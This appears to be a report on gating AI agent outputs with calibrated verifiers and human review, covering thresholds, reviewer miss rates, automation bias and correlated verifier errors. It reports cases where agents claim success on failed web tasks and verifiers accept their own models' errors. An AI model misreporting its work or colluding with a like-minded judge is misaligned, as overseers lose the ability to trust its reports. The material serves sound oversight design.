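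Random audits also help when a gate's thresholds are fixed. Alves and Vermeersch recommend having people review a fraction of the high-scored answers to detect changes and collect new training data. If a gate accepts 1,000 outputs a week and people audit 2% of them, they collect 60 labels in three weeks, just enough to support a 5% error limit if none of the audited outputs is wrong.

### What the guarantees leave out

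The guarantees apply only to averages over all cases. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this for their method, which uses only the score, not the type of question. Suppose 80% of the accepted claims are about sales figures, with 2% of them wrong, and the other 20% are about company ownership, with 17% wrong. The error rate across all accepted claims is 5%, but anyone who relies on the ownership claims faces more than three times that rate. The company can set a separate threshold for each kind of claim, but each threshold needs its own labelled sample.

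Apart from Selective Strong Verification, the methods assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. How much a mismatch matters depends on what differs. In Goo and colleagues' test, harder errors reduced the catch rate from 90% to 37%. Jung and colleagues' thresholds, set on answers from one group of chatbots, still met the target in more than 90% of splits when tested on answers from others. A change in the agent after calibration can also break the assumption.

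Every method also assumes that the labels are correct. If 6% of accepted claims are wrong and the people who label them miss one error in five, the measured rate is 4.8%, and with a large enough sample, the gate will wrongly pass a test against a 5% target. The experts' errors in the DeepFact tests showed that such mistakes are common in difficult material. Rehman and Yeh had the same language model write the answers and label the claims, so it could have labelled claims as supported when it couldn't recognise their errors. Labelling more outputs in the same way wouldn't reveal these mistakes, but a second person who independently relabels part of the sample could find some of them.

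## How well calibrated verifiers are in tests

Tests of verifiers usually report calibration as an average over all outputs, but a gate accepts only those with the highest scores. Alves and Vermeersch compared eight scoring methods, and three tied for the lowest calibration error, 0.07. At an accuracy target of 95%, a gate using any of these three could accept no more than 0.5% of the answers.

### Six scores for the same kind of answer

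The answers came from Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. About 98% of the 10,705 questions were from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer. A program compared each answer with reference answers and marked 81% as correct. The table leaves out two of the eight methods, both variants of the text classifier. Coverage is the share of answers that a gate can accept while meeting the accuracy target.

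| Score | Calibration error | Resolution | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal states | 0.22 | 0.064 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Classifier on the text | 0.30 | 0.06 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.11 | 0.051 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Laya, a model built for yes/no decisions | 0.07 | 0.029 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Prompted judge | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
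| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0% | 0% |

The prompted judge is Gemma 2 itself, which reads the passage, question and answer in a separate call and writes a short reason and a probability. The judge's scores and the stated confidences cluster near the base rate, so both have low calibration error and low resolution.

Resolution explains only part of the difference. Laya and the judge have the same resolution, but if 90% of the accepted answers must be correct, the gate can accept 57.3% of all answers using Laya's scores and 0.5% using the judge's. The judge used only 13 different scores and gave most answers the same one, so the gate has few thresholds to choose from. With the judge's scores, a threshold of 0.5 accepts about 87% of the answers, and 87% of those are correct. Reaching 90% requires a threshold that only about 50 answers pass.

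Laya's scores vary continuously, but too many of the answers it scores highest are wrong, so its coverage drops sharply between the 90% and 95% accuracy targets. ROC-AUC doesn't show this kind of drop because it averages over all thresholds. The classifier on internal states had a ROC-AUC of 0.88 and the text classifier 0.80, a modest gap compared with the difference in their coverage at 95% accuracy.

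The classifier on internal states has a large calibration error because its scores are too low. Alves and Vermeersch gave correct answers less weight in training, and grading was stricter there because each training question had only one reference answer, while test questions often had several. As a result, a threshold of 0.53 was enough for 95% accuracy. After Platt scaling, all eight methods had a calibration error of at most 0.02, and differences in their Brier scores reflected differences in resolution. The Brier score was 0.09 for the classifier on internal states, 0.13 for Laya and the judge, and 0.15 for stated confidence, barely better than the 0.16 for always giving the base rate.

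Overconfidence shows up in the false acceptance rates. At a threshold of 0.5, stated confidence let through 91% of the wrong answers, Laya 70%, the judge 60%, token probability 44% and the classifier on internal states 18%.

### New datasets and other limits

On the six unfamiliar datasets, the accuracy of accepted answers fell to 88% with an unchanged threshold. Alves and Vermeersch also chose new thresholds using the answers from these datasets, which is the most favourable case. The classifier on internal states could then accept 20.7% of the answers at 95% accuracy, a third of its earlier coverage. No other method could accept more than 0.4%.

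The 88% average hides large differences between datasets. On RelationExtraction, where the language model answered 82% of the questions correctly, 94% of the accepted answers were correct. On DROP, where it answered half the questions correctly, 75% of the accepted answers were correct. On TextbookQA, 89% of the accepted answers were correct, but the gate accepted only 21% of the correct ones. A single threshold can therefore be too lenient for one kind of question and too strict for another.

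The test provides little evidence about questions without a passage. On 164 questions about common misconceptions, the judge's ROC-AUC was 0.66 and the internal-state classifier's was 0.62, a gap too small to show which is better with so few questions. Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study, and they haven't released the code.

### How an average hides errors at the top

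Suppose a verifier gives 900 outputs a score of 0.60, and 60% of them are correct. It gives another 100 outputs a score of 0.97, but only 87% of those are correct. The calibration error is

0.9 × |0.60 − 0.60| + 0.1 × |0.87 − 0.97| = 0.01

This is better than any result in the table above. But a gate with an accept threshold of 0.95 accepts only the second group, so 13% of the outputs it accepts are wrong, more than four times the 3% that the scores imply.

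A small group can have a large error without much effect on the average. If the accept threshold lies on the boundary between two bins, the difference between the average score and the accuracy of the accepted outputs obeys

difference ≤ calibration error / coverage

In the example, the limit is 0.01 / 0.10, or ten percentage points, and the actual difference equals it. The rescaled classifier on internal states has a calibration error of 0.006 and can accept 62% of answers, so its limit is about one percentage point. For a gate that accepts only 0.5% of outputs, a calibration error of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.01 / 0.005, or 2, which isn't useful because the difference can't exceed 1.

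Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Most tests use ten bins, so scores of 0.91 and 0.99 fall into the same one. If 50 outputs score 0.91 and all are correct, while another 50 score 0.99 and 45 are correct, the bin has an average score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 95%. Its calibration error is zero, but a gate with an accept threshold of 0.95 accepts only the second 50, and 10% of those are wrong. To avoid both problems, a tester can report how many outputs score above the accept threshold and how many of those are wrong.

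### Claims about trivia and misconceptions

Abbasli and colleagues tested claim scores on answers from six models, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and questions from TruthfulQA that are built around misconceptions. For models such as GPT-4o, the score can combine the model's stated confidence in a claim with how often the claim recurs when the model answers again. GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.006 on TriviaQA and 0.412 on TruthfulQA.

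The excellent calibration on TriviaQA came with weak ranking, with a ROC-AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.77 for a baseline that used only the probability of the answer's text. The baseline had a calibration error of 0.090 but a better Brier score, 0.163 against 0.208. The baseline would probably be the better starting point for a gate, although rescaling didn't fix its calibration here. Temperature scaling, a simpler relative of Platt scaling, left the error at 0.096, and Platt scaling raised it to 0.232. Rescaling therefore needs to be tested on fresh data.

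Abbasli and colleagues attribute the failure on TruthfulQA to questions with false premises, which lead GPT-4o to produce false claims with high confidence. They recommend an outside check, such as a search for evidence or a second model used to question the first about contradictions. The second-model method had a calibration error of 0.112 on the same questions.

Their other figures fit this explanation poorly. They also measured the average error rate as a gate accepts more answers, starting with the highest scores. For GPT-4o on TruthfulQA it was only 0.2%, although the scores ranked answers worse than chance (ROC-AUC 0.37). With such a poor ranking, the error rate could be that low only if nearly all the answers were labelled correct. The scores would then have been too low, not too high.

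The comparison also involves two different scores, since the reported settings used only recurrence on TriviaQA and only stated confidence on TruthfulQA. The results are a good reason not to assume that a calibration figure from one dataset holds for another, but they don't show how false premises affect confidence.

Another method in the test, HalluMeasure, had a calibration error of only 0.001 on TriviaQA answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its Brier score was 0.307, worse than the 0.25 that a verifier gets by always answering 0.50. Accurate probabilities can't produce such a poor Brier score, so either errors in opposite directions cancelled out within wide bins, or the two figures describe different sets of scores.

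### Long answers without outside evidence

Bouchard and colleagues compared methods that score claims in long answers without using outside evidence. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 500 biographies and 400 texts on science and geography. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each claim by comparing it with Wikipedia.

Bouchard and colleagues recommend a method in which the model answers the same question ten more times. A small language model then estimates the probability that each new answer implies the claim, and the score is the average of these probabilities. The table compares this method with two others on the biographies. The ranges cover the five models.

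| Score | ROC-AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average support from ten new answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.09–0.23 |
| PageRank | 0.69–0.77 | 0.63–0.78 |

PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, here scores claims using a network that links each claim to the answers that imply it. It ranks claims almost as well as average support does. But its values add up to 1 across the network, so each one is close to zero, and its calibration error is about as large as the share of correct claims, though rescaling could correct this.

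On the science and geography texts, average support had a ROC-AUC of only 0.67 to 0.72. Five new answers worked almost as well as ten, so more sampling is unlikely to help much.

Bouchard and colleagues also removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, which raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. About 10% of the remaining claims were still wrong, twice the 5% that a 95% target allows.

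They report that a threshold chosen on one dataset works well on the other. For each scoring method, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score on biographies written by Llama 4 and applied it to the science and geography texts, then did the same in the other direction. F1 fell by at most 0.028 for claims. However, 69% of the claims in the biographies were correct, so accepting every claim would give an F1 of about 0.81, while the best thresholds reached 0.81 to 0.85. On the science and geography texts, accepting everything does as well as the best threshold. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a strict accept threshold would carry over.

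A threshold tuned for one scoring method can fail badly when used with another. On sentences from the science and geography texts, one method's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.21 when it used a threshold tuned for a different method. A company that changes its verifier needs a new threshold even if the agent and the task stay the same.

### Fact-checking with evidence

Verifiers that search for evidence can do much better on simple claims. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested one such agent, running on GPT-5.4, on 95 claims from fields such as science, history and medicine. The agent can search the web and academic papers or run code, in up to eight rounds. It then gives a verdict of "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", a confidence and the type of source it relied on. A gate would send the uncertain claims to a person.

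| Method | Claims answered | Wrong among answered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without tools | 95 | 3 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 95 | 2 | 0.010 |
| Yang's agent | 89 | 2 | 0.051 |

The error counts are calculated from the accuracies Yang reports. The agent left six claims undecided but made as many errors as the plain web search, which decided every claim. In this test, declining to answer would have added six human reviews without reducing errors.

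The calibration figures put the agent at a disadvantage, because Yang counts every "uncertain" verdict as a wrong answer. For example, six "uncertain" verdicts with a reported confidence of 0.5 can add about 0.03 to the agent's calibration error. A gate would treat these verdicts as requests for review, so the agent's calibration should be measured on the 89 claims it answered.

The claims were also easy, since GPT-5.4 got 97% of them right without any tools. The web search made two errors in 95 claims, so its true error rate could be as high as 6.5% at 95% confidence. The test can't establish that either method meets a 5% limit, or which is better. Five of the six undecided claims rested on web pages, news or forums, but so did most of the claims the agent decided.

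### Verifying agents that use a computer

Whether an agent has completed a task on a website is often harder to judge than whether a claim is true. A booking may fail on a page that appears in only one of a hundred screenshots, and the agent may report success anyway. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a verifier for such work, called the Universal Verifier. It works as follows:

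1. It writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, without seeing what the agent did.
2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the criteria and gives the screenshots precedence over the agent's own account.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
5. It gives a verdict of success or failure on the outcome, separate from a score for how well the agent worked.

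An agent that follows the right steps to make a booking but can't get past a login page gets full marks for its process, even though the task failed. A gate has to use the outcome verdict, because the user still has no booking.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier ones, WebVoyager's evaluator and WebJudge, on two sets of runs by the same small web agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled the first set, which had 140 runs. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the second, which had 106 runs on other tasks.

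| Verifier and model | False acceptance, first set | Successes rejected, first set | False acceptance, second set | Successes rejected, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

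With a stronger model, the earlier verifiers accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. The Universal Verifier had the lowest false acceptance rate on both sets, but it rejected almost a third of the successful runs. These rejections do much more harm if the gate discards the work than if a person reviews it first.

About 1% of the runs that the verifier accepted in the first set were failures, compared with more than a third in the second, a far larger difference than the false acceptance rates suggest. The second set had a higher false acceptance rate, but fewer of its runs also succeeded in the first place. The figures imply a success rate of about 17%, compared with about 58% in the first set. With the second set's success rate and the first set's false acceptance rate, about 6% of accepted runs would be failures. With the first set's success rate and the second set's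 false acceptance rate, about 8% would be.

The second set is also the fairer test. Rosset and colleagues used the verifier's agreement with the labels on the first set to improve it over 32 experiments, so its design may fit those runs too closely. But the second set is small, and the verifier accepted only about 20 of its runs, so the error rate among accepted runs is uncertain.

An agent's measured success rate also depends on the verifier. On WebVoyager tasks, the small web agent's success rate was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own evaluator and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. For an agent based on GPT-5, the rates were 90.6% and 71.0%. A company that takes its base rate from published benchmark results may start with a figure that is far too high.

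These tests don't measure calibration, because their outcome verdict is only success or failure. The earlier tests by King and colleagues on office and programming tasks, and by Zhang and colleagues on medical diagnoses, measure it for whole agent runs. But none of these studies compares an agent's stated confidence in its own finished task with the outcome. Alves and Vermeersch's test comes closest, but its stated confidences are for single short answers.

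### Disagreement about what counts as success

People often disagree about whether an agent succeeded. On the second set, Cohen's kappa for outcomes was 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators and 0.58 between the Universal Verifier and the annotators' majority verdict, so the verifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. After reading the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. In these cases the verifier had detected a failure that they had missed, although some annotators may also have deferred to it.

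Rosset and colleagues found similar problems in AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of 1,302 agent runs with expert labels. They examined 30 runs that the experts had labelled as successes and judged 8 of them to be failures. In a sample this small, that result is compatible with a true share between 12% and 46%. Some of the 8 cases may reflect a different standard rather than a mistake by the experts, because Rosset and colleagues applied their own definition of success. Under that definition, for example, an unrequested purchase normally makes the outcome a failure.

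On AgentRewardBench, no automatic judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were labeled failures. If the labels count some failures as successes, the true share could be higher.

Label errors also limit how low an accepted error rate anyone can measure. AgentRewardBench's human annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. If each makes independent errors at the same rate e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so the observed 10.7% disagreement implies an e of about 5.7%. If 2% of a gate's accepted outputs were really wrong, annotators with this error rate would mark many correct outputs as wrong, and the measured rate would be about 7.5%. The gate would then fail a test against a 5% limit that it actually meets.

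A majority vote among three such annotators would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. This calculation also assumes that their errors are independent, but all three will probably miss a failure that is hard to see in the screenshots.

### Accuracy above a score of 0.95

The main results of these studies include no separate accuracy figure for outputs with a raw score above 0.95. Some of the studies plot accuracy by score in ten bins, the highest of which starts at 0.90. Alves and Vermeersch set accuracy targets of 95% and 97% and searched for the score threshold that gives each accuracy. The threshold for 95% was 0.53, which doesn't show how accurate answers are when the score exceeds 0.95.

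The most direct evidence on using a target as a threshold is the test by Jung and colleagues in the previous section, where accepted verdicts on chatbot answers almost never reached the target. Nothing in the later studies suggests that a threshold of 0.95 would be safer without calibration.

The warning about averages also applies to agents' outputs, because it follows from arithmetic rather than from a particular dataset. Good calibration and good ranking didn't always go together in tests on short answers, claims in long texts and medical agents. The coverage figures don't carry over to agents' outputs, because an answer copied from a passage has little in common with a market report or a booking. Even with the same agent and verifier, the error rate among accepted outputs can change a lot from one set of tasks to another, as the two sets of web tasks show.

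A company therefore has to measure its own accepted error rate, which it can do by labelling a sample drawn only from outputs above the accept threshold. If its gate accepts 10% of outputs, a random sample of all outputs would have to contain about 590 to include 59 accepted ones. Sampling only accepted outputs reduces the work to 59 labels, or 177 if three people label each output.

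## What human review adds and what it misses

The formulas for the two thresholds assume a reviewer who always decides correctly. Real reviewers miss some errors and reject some correct outputs. With thresholds of 0.95 and 0.70, even a moderate number of these mistakes makes review cost more than it saves.

### The cost of a reviewer's mistakes

Let m be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. At score p, the expected cost of a review is the review itself plus the errors that get past it:

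Review: 1 + m · F · (1 − p)

Accepting without review still costs F · (1 − p), and rejecting costs G · p. With F = 20 and G = 1.43, both equal the cost of 1.33 reviews at p = 0.933 (20 × 0.067 and 1.43 × 0.933). If review isn't the cheapest action at that score, it isn't the cheapest at any other. Review at that score costs 1 + 1.33m, which is less than 1.33 only if m, the share of errors reviewers miss, is below 25%. If reviewers miss more than 25% of errors, the review band should disappear, leaving a single threshold of 0.93.

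Lower miss rates also narrow the band. The accept threshold becomes 1 − 1/((1 − m) · F), and the reject threshold becomes (1 + m · F) / (G + m · F):

| Errors missed | Reject threshold | Accept threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.950 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.947 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.944 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.938 |
| 25% | no band | no band |

If the reviewer misses 10% of errors, the growth claim from the market report, which scored 0.82, should no longer go to a person, because reviewing it costs 1.36 and rejecting it costs 1.17.

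The highest tolerable miss rate is 1 − 1/F − 1/G, which is also the width of a perfect reviewer's band (0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25). Much weaker reviewers are therefore worth using when the work would take a lot of time or money to redo. For the overnight data analysis with G = 10, review is worthwhile if the reviewer misses less than 85% of errors.

If the reviewer also rejects a share w of correct outputs, the limit applies to m + w. A reviewer's overall error rate is a weighted average of m and w, so it can't exceed their sum. With F = 20 and G = 1.43, a reviewer who judges fewer than 75% of outputs correctly is therefore never worth using.

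### Experts checking research claims

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students for the DeepFact experiment to check research reports written by AI agents. Each student had published on the subject as first author. The students wrote the questions for the reports and chose the reports they felt most confident checking. A quarter of the sentences belonged to a hidden test. Of its 143 sentences, 120 contained planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The students knew about the hidden test and knew they had to pass it to receive full pay.

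Working alone, the reviewers reported high confidence but judged 87 of the 143 test sentences correctly (60.8%). They missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 errors (28% to 47%), depending on how many of the 23 correct sentences they wrongly rejected. Even the lower rate is above the 25% limit.

The students then saw a verifier's verdicts and reasons and decided whether to change their own. They repeated this with two stronger verifiers. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%, at which point they missed at most 13 of the 120 errors, or 11%. The published percentages imply these counts for the first audit:

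| Student alone | Verifier | Sentences | Student right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 64 | 64 |
| right | wrong | 23 | 19 |
| wrong | right | 40 | 32 |
| wrong | wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students usually recognised which side had the better evidence. But when they and the verifier were both wrong, the audit never led them to the right answer. The later gains came with stronger verifiers, which provided new evidence. Some of the improvement may also come from rechecking the sentences, since no group did so without a verifier.

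The students knew that some of their own verdicts and some of the verifier's were wrong, and they were told to change a verdict only for stronger evidence. A reviewer clearing a queue under time pressure may be less careful.

### Reviewing what a model is unsure about

A gate sends people the outputs its verifier is uncertain about, and these may be hard for people too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The verifier searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that agreed with the majority. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Paid online raters with no special training in fact-checking were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

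On the 280 sentences where the verifier's confidence was 0.62 or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the raters' majority vote reached 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, but the raters' accuracy was still below the 75% minimum for the example costs.

The review also took about 61 hours, since the 280 sentences had an average of 5.5 ratings each and raters completed about 25 ratings an hour. The raters got about 30 more sentences right than the verifier did, so each additional correct verdict took about two hours of work.

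People did worse in a broader test, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). More than 420 participants answered questions on specialist knowledge, long documents and deception, among other subjects. On 122 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, the model was right 37.7% of the time and people were right 28.4% of the time. A gate that replaced the model's answers to these questions with people's answers would have lowered accuracy.

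On the full test set, choosing between the human's answer and the model's by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence didn't reliably identify those questions. The participants answered questions themselves instead of checking an agent's finished work, so the figures don't directly measure how often a reviewer would miss an error. But they show that a low score is no reason to expect a person to do better. A company has to measure its reviewers' accuracy on outputs from the human review band.

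### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion without checking it properly. People also tend to miss rare errors, because after many correct items they expect the next one to be correct. Both tendencies can affect people who approve an agent's requests one after another.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and describes how they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

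In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue, a long run of harmless requests, or both could explain the decline.

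Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 it let through, so a second check by them would have added almost nothing.

These figures come from a company arguing for its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. The testers also judged single commands in the middle of other work, unlike a reviewer whose only task is to check a report. Anthropic itself says that the classifier doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

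Errors are more common in a review band than in such a session. If the scores are calibrated, 5% of the outputs at the top of the band and 30% of those at the bottom are wrong, compared with 1% of accepted outputs with a score of 0.99. Because errors are rarer among these accepted outputs, people who audit them may miss a larger share of the errors than reviewers in the band do.

A company can measure how much an auditor misses by planting known errors among the outputs. Suppose 30 of 1,000 accepted outputs are wrong and the auditor finds 18 of them, which suggests an error rate of 1.8%. If the company has also planted 50 errors and the auditor catches 30 of those, the catch rate is 60%, and dividing 1.8% by 0.6 gives the true rate of 3%. The correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting also makes errors more common, which may keep the auditor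 alert.

### What the reviewer should see

In a review band from 0.70 to 0.95, every score means the output is probably correct, so showing reviewers the score encourages automation bias. A reviewer who follows the score accepts everything and catches no errors.

Jain and colleagues compared ten kinds of assistance. When raters saw the verifier's verdict, confidence and explanation, they relied on it too much. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the verifier was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this evidence, the combined accuracy of raters and verifier reached 91.3%. If the confidence threshold was still 0.62, the raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences must have risen from 71.3% to about 85%.

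As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that suggested a verdict became harmful. A company therefore needs to repeat such a test with its experienced reviewers.

Earlier work found a similar problem with explanations. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports over-reliance among people who checked claims with explanations from ChatGPT. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) summarises studies in which explanations seemed to make people follow right and wrong predictions alike. In the test by Xu and colleagues, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but the rise where it was wrong was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

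Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, studied whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people spot its errors. They gave 19 undergraduates answers to competition-level mathematics problems, some with the model's reasoning and some without. The reasoning showed no sign of helping. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without it and 80.9% with it. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the difference amounts to about four judgments out of 152 and could easily be chance.

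For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues replaced the students with three language models, whose judgments agreed moderately with the students'. The researchers divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without seeing the reasoning. Balanced verifiability is the raters' average accuracy across the four groups once they see the reasoning. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. A simple average over all answers would give a high score to a rater who accepts every answer from a model that is usually right.

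More accurate models tended to score lower on this measure, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. Rewriting the least confident answers in more hesitant language usually improved the score by less than 0.02. Hedging every answer often worked as well as hedging only the uncertain ones, because the models' confidence didn't identify their errors well enough.

Adding outside information worked better. For factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim in the reasoning and mark the doubtful ones raised the measure by 0.03 to 0.09. For mathematics, comparing the reasoning with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out disagreements raised it by 0.02 to 0.08. These gains are small, and only language models judged them. They suggest that a reviewer of the market report needs to see the two trade bodies' growth figures side by side more than the agent's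 explanation of why 12% is right. The reviewer could also give a verdict before seeing the verifier's, which Jain and colleagues say reduced over-reliance in earlier research.

### The workload

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs a day, 30% of them fall in the review band, and each review takes 10 minutes. The 300 reviews take 50 hours a day, which is more than six people can do in eight-hour shifts. Difficult material takes longer. Checking the 944 sentences in the DeepFact collection took over 400 expert-hours including the audits, or at least 25 minutes per sentence. At that rate, the 300 reviews would take about 127 hours a day.

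The company could halve the time per review and save 25 hours a day, but reviewers would probably miss more errors. If the average score in the band is 0.85 and the scores are calibrated, 45 of the 300 outputs are wrong. With F = 20, an accepted error costs as much as twenty 10-minute reviews, or 200 minutes of review time. The 25 hours saved equal the cost of 7.5 accepted errors, so faster reviewing loses money if reviewers miss eight or more additional errors a day. Longer shifts are also risky, because Huang and colleagues saw attention decline over long sessions in their pilot study.

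If reviewers don't have time for the whole band, they should start with scores near 0.93, where a review saves the most compared with accepting or rejecting. At a score of 0.72, even a perfect reviewer saves only 3% of the cost of a review, so raising the reject threshold shortens the queue with the least loss when the work costs little to redo.

### Why more checks also reject more correct work

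A reviewer who can't check a whole output can ask about parts of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this mathematically. The reviewer chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and the reviewer carries it out. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

Suppose a reviewer performs a check correctly with probability at least c, and a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − c · (1 − q). A true claim passes with probability at least a · c, where a is the lowest probability that the model answers adequately. Multiplying the bounds for several checks bounds the probability that a claim passes all of them. The checks don't have to be independent, as long as each bound holds whatever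 happened before.

One of the paper's examples sets q = 0.20 and a = 1. The value of c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 with each check as the person tires. The bounds are then:

| Checks, all of which must pass | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% |
| 11 | below 0.01% | 80.1% |
| 12 | below 0.01% | 78.0% |

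The values in both columns fall as checks are added. If the company wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones, it can use between 2 and 11 checks. With more than 11, reviewers would mistakenly reject too many true claims, because each check is another chance for a mistake.

Several small checks can still be better than one large one. In another example, a person has to verify a matrix product with a fixed amount of effort. If they recalculate the whole product, they may make a mistake, and the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2%. Five random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time, lower that limit to 3.3%, but the minimum chance of accepting a correct product also falls, from 93.8% to 91.1%. Zhang and colleagues based these figures on assumptions about how demanding each task is and did not test people. If the full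 calculation were half as demanding as they assumed, its limit would be 3.4% and the five tests would have almost no advantage.

Random checks of a report are much weaker, because a single wrong claim is easy to miss among many correct ones. If one of forty claims is wrong, a randomly chosen check finds it with probability 1/40. Five independent draws find it about 12% of the time, and a 95% chance would take 119 draws, which is more work than checking all forty claims once.

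## Errors that receive high scores

Reviewers can't correct a wrong output that scores above the accept threshold, because the gate never sends it to them. Some of these errors start with misleading tool output or an omission. Others come from interactions between the agent, the verifier and the gate, and can persist even if each part did well when tested separately.

### Errors that agent and verifier share

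Suppose many websites have copied a false story that the second-largest supplier left the market. If the agent and the verifier both learned it in training, the agent repeats it and the verifier confirms it with high confidence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

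Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. They recommend using true labels to measure error rates separately for each pair of model and judge. A false acceptance rate measured on another agent's errors may therefore underestimate how often a gate accepts its own agent's errors.

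Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small model got 41% right on a multiple-choice version of the test and Llama got 51%. Across nine judges, similarity and judges' scores had correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy.

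These judges worked from memory, but having the evidence doesn't always help. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images, then checked answers in a new session with the image in view. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts half of another model's errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. When the models solved the problem again without seeing the proposed answer, they made the same error, or a compatible one, in 79% of cases.

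### How much a second verifier adds

A company might require two verifiers to approve each output. If each misses a share f of wrong outputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = f² + ρ · f · (1 − f)

If each of two verifiers misses 10% of wrong outputs (f = 0.10) and their misses are independent, 1% of wrong outputs get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second verifier catches 45% of the errors that the first one misses.

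Correlations of this size occur among current models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

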